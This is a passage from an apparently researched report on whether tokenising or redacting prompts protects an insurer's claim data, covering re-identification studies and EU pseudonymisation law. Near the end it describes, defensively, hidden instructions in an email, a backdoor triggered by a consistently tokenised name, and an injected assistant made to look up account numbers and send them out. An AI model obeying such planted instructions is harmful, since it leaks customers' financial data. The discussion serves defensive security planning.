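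That first step is a problem for Calder because a model with web access has to read the unprotected text, and its search queries could reveal some of it. Calder could run the model on its own servers, but the queries would still leave the company. AURA is better suited to data that a company wants to publish or share for research than to an adjuster's everyday prompts. It also gives no guarantee against stronger attackers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

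### Whether the text is still useful

Saha and colleagues found that redaction made text only slightly less useful. They trained three small models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then tested them on redacted documents. One model scored 0.86 on the original text, 0.86 with labels in place of the private details and 0.84 with a row of Xs instead. The largest drop for any model was 0.03, even though the documents contained 86 private details on average. Redaction also had little effect in most tests where models classified the purpose of doctors' remarks to patients.

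Neither task depends much on who the people are. A court's decision depends on what happened to the applicant, and a doctor's question about pain has the same purpose whatever the patient's name is. The results are evidence that redacted text can stay useful, but the models only chose categories, so the tests don't show whether a chatbot could write a correct letter from redacted text. The researchers used a separate English detection tool for these tests. They did not try to re-identify anyone, so the results are not evidence that redacted text is safe.

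The results for Presidio on the 53 interviews are consistent with this. It kept 95.6% of the information and left at least half of the people identifiable to the strongest attacker, because many of the details that make a text useful also identify people. Prϵϵmpt, which encrypts some values and adds noise to others, similarly did well on translation and simple questions because it left most of the text unchanged.

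Usefulness therefore depends on the task. Invented values do no harm in a payment letter. But Calder's assistant needs a claimant's occupation, the date of his accident and the doctor's findings to judge whether a back injury fits his account of his work, and those details could also identify him.

### Is it only surface protection?

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that removing or masking parts of a prompt gives "surface-level protection" and can mislead users into feeling safe. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that more than half did not discuss the limits of their methods. They also found 11 public tools, all meant for general chatbot use. They argue that masking may be good enough for someone polishing casual emails, but not for an employee working with confidential company documents.

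The test results support their claim that masking is shallow. Tools that find most of the listed values still leave many people identifiable, especially when the attacker can search the web. The claim about false security is harder to judge because none of these experiments measured whether people paste more confidential text when they believe software is protecting them. The worry is reasonable, and Calder could test it by comparing what adjusters send before and after it installs such a tool.

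Ganesh and colleagues also consider the reply that imperfect protection is better than none. The best argument for this is that tokenisation removes the values a criminal can most easily abuse. Someone who steals a log of names and account numbers can commit fraud at once. If the log contains random tokens instead, the thief has to work out who each person is, and even then won't have the account numbers, because they are not on the web.

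The evidence shows that redaction can work well for values in a standard form. In a test by Krčo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 missed only 1% of direct identifiers when each was written plainly and was the only personal detail in the text. The worst of the four tools they compared missed 33%, so the choice of tool matters. Values in unusual forms are harder to detect. If an adjuster types an account number with words between the digits, the tool may miss it and the number may reach the provider unchanged.

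The argument is much weaker for medical information. Tokenisation usually leaves the diagnosis in the text so that the model can use it, and anyone who works out the claimant's name can link it to the diagnosis. Well-known policyholders are at greater risk because the web has more information to match against the file. Tokenisation is therefore worth using for account numbers and identity numbers, but Calder should treat the rest of a tokenised claim file as confidential.

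### What tokenisation leaves unprotected

Tokenisation can't protect a secret that has no separate value to replace. Suppose a Calder manager asks a chatbot to improve a memo about withdrawing flood cover from three towns. Software could replace the manager's name and perhaps the names of the towns, but the provider would still receive the plan. Similarly, software can recognise an access key in source code by its form and replace it, but it can't hide how the program works without making the code useless to the model. In the Samsung case, tokenisation would have left most of the source code and the meeting transcript readable.

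The software doesn't stop data poisoning either. It would pass on the customer's false statement that people have 90 days to report water damage, as well as hidden instructions in an email, because neither contains anything sensitive. A backdoor triggered by a garage's name could also survive if Calder replaces the name with the same token in every training document and every later prompt, because the token can then act as the trigger. Using a new token each time would prevent this.

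Tokenisation also fails if the assistant is allowed to restore the real values. Suppose Calder lets the assistant look up account numbers to fill in payment forms. An attacker who gets it to follow hidden instructions could make it look up the numbers and send them out. It would be safer for Calder to deny the assistant access to the lookup and restore the values only after an adjuster has approved the form and its recipient.

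### Evidence from real breaches

These experiments all used prepared text, and none studied a breach at a company, so they can't show how much tokenisation reduces the harm when someone steals real records.

Good evidence that tokenisation works would come from an incident in which a thief took tokenised data but did not breach the vault, and investigators then checked whether anyone had identified the people in the data or misused it. A vendor's statement that its customers suffered no losses would be weaker evidence. A comparison of similar companies with and without tokenisation would help, but companies that buy it may also have better security in other ways.

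Tokenisation could have limited what was exposed in DeepSeek's open database of chat histories. Anyone who had replaced names and account numbers before sending a message would have kept those values out of the database, but the rest of the conversation would still have been readable.

### How EU law treats tokenised data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Text is pseudonymised if substitutes hide the person's identity but someone keeps the information needed to reverse them. Tokenised text with a vault is a typical example. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, explains in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* that pseudonymisation weakens the link between the data and the person while anonymisation removes it, and that only truly anonymised data falls outside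 the law.

Companies have long disagreed with regulators about whether pseudonymised data is still personal data for a recipient who can't reverse it. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board took the strict view that pseudonymised data remains personal data if additional information could link it to someone, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025).

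The EU's highest court took a more flexible view that September, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments and passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision.

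The Court of Justice of the EU held on appeal that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). It may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. But the SRB's duty to inform people applied when it collected the comments, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could later identify who wrote them. The court also held that a personal opinion is information about the person who expressed it. It set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

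The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way as those rules, so the ruling also matters for companies. The court said that the right perspective for assessing the data depends on the circumstances, and it used the SRB's perspective for the duty to inform. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* is therefore too broad in describing the ruling as requiring an assessment from the recipient's perspective.

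If Calder has customers in the EU, their tokenised claim files are still personal data for Calder because it holds the vault. Calder must tell those customers that the model's provider will receive their data, even if the provider sees only substitute tokens. Whether the files are personal data for the provider depends on whether it could realistically identify someone from them. A provider whose models can search the web would find it hard to argue that it couldn't do so, at least with a detailed medical file. Krčo and colleagues report that the UK's data protection regulator, in recent guidance, specifically asks companies to consider whether language models could re-identify people.

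In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published draft guidelines on anonymisation for public comment. They are the first EU-level guidance on the subject since 2014, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

EU governments are also negotiating changes to the GDPR itself. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The governments still have to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, so Calder can't yet rely on the new standards.
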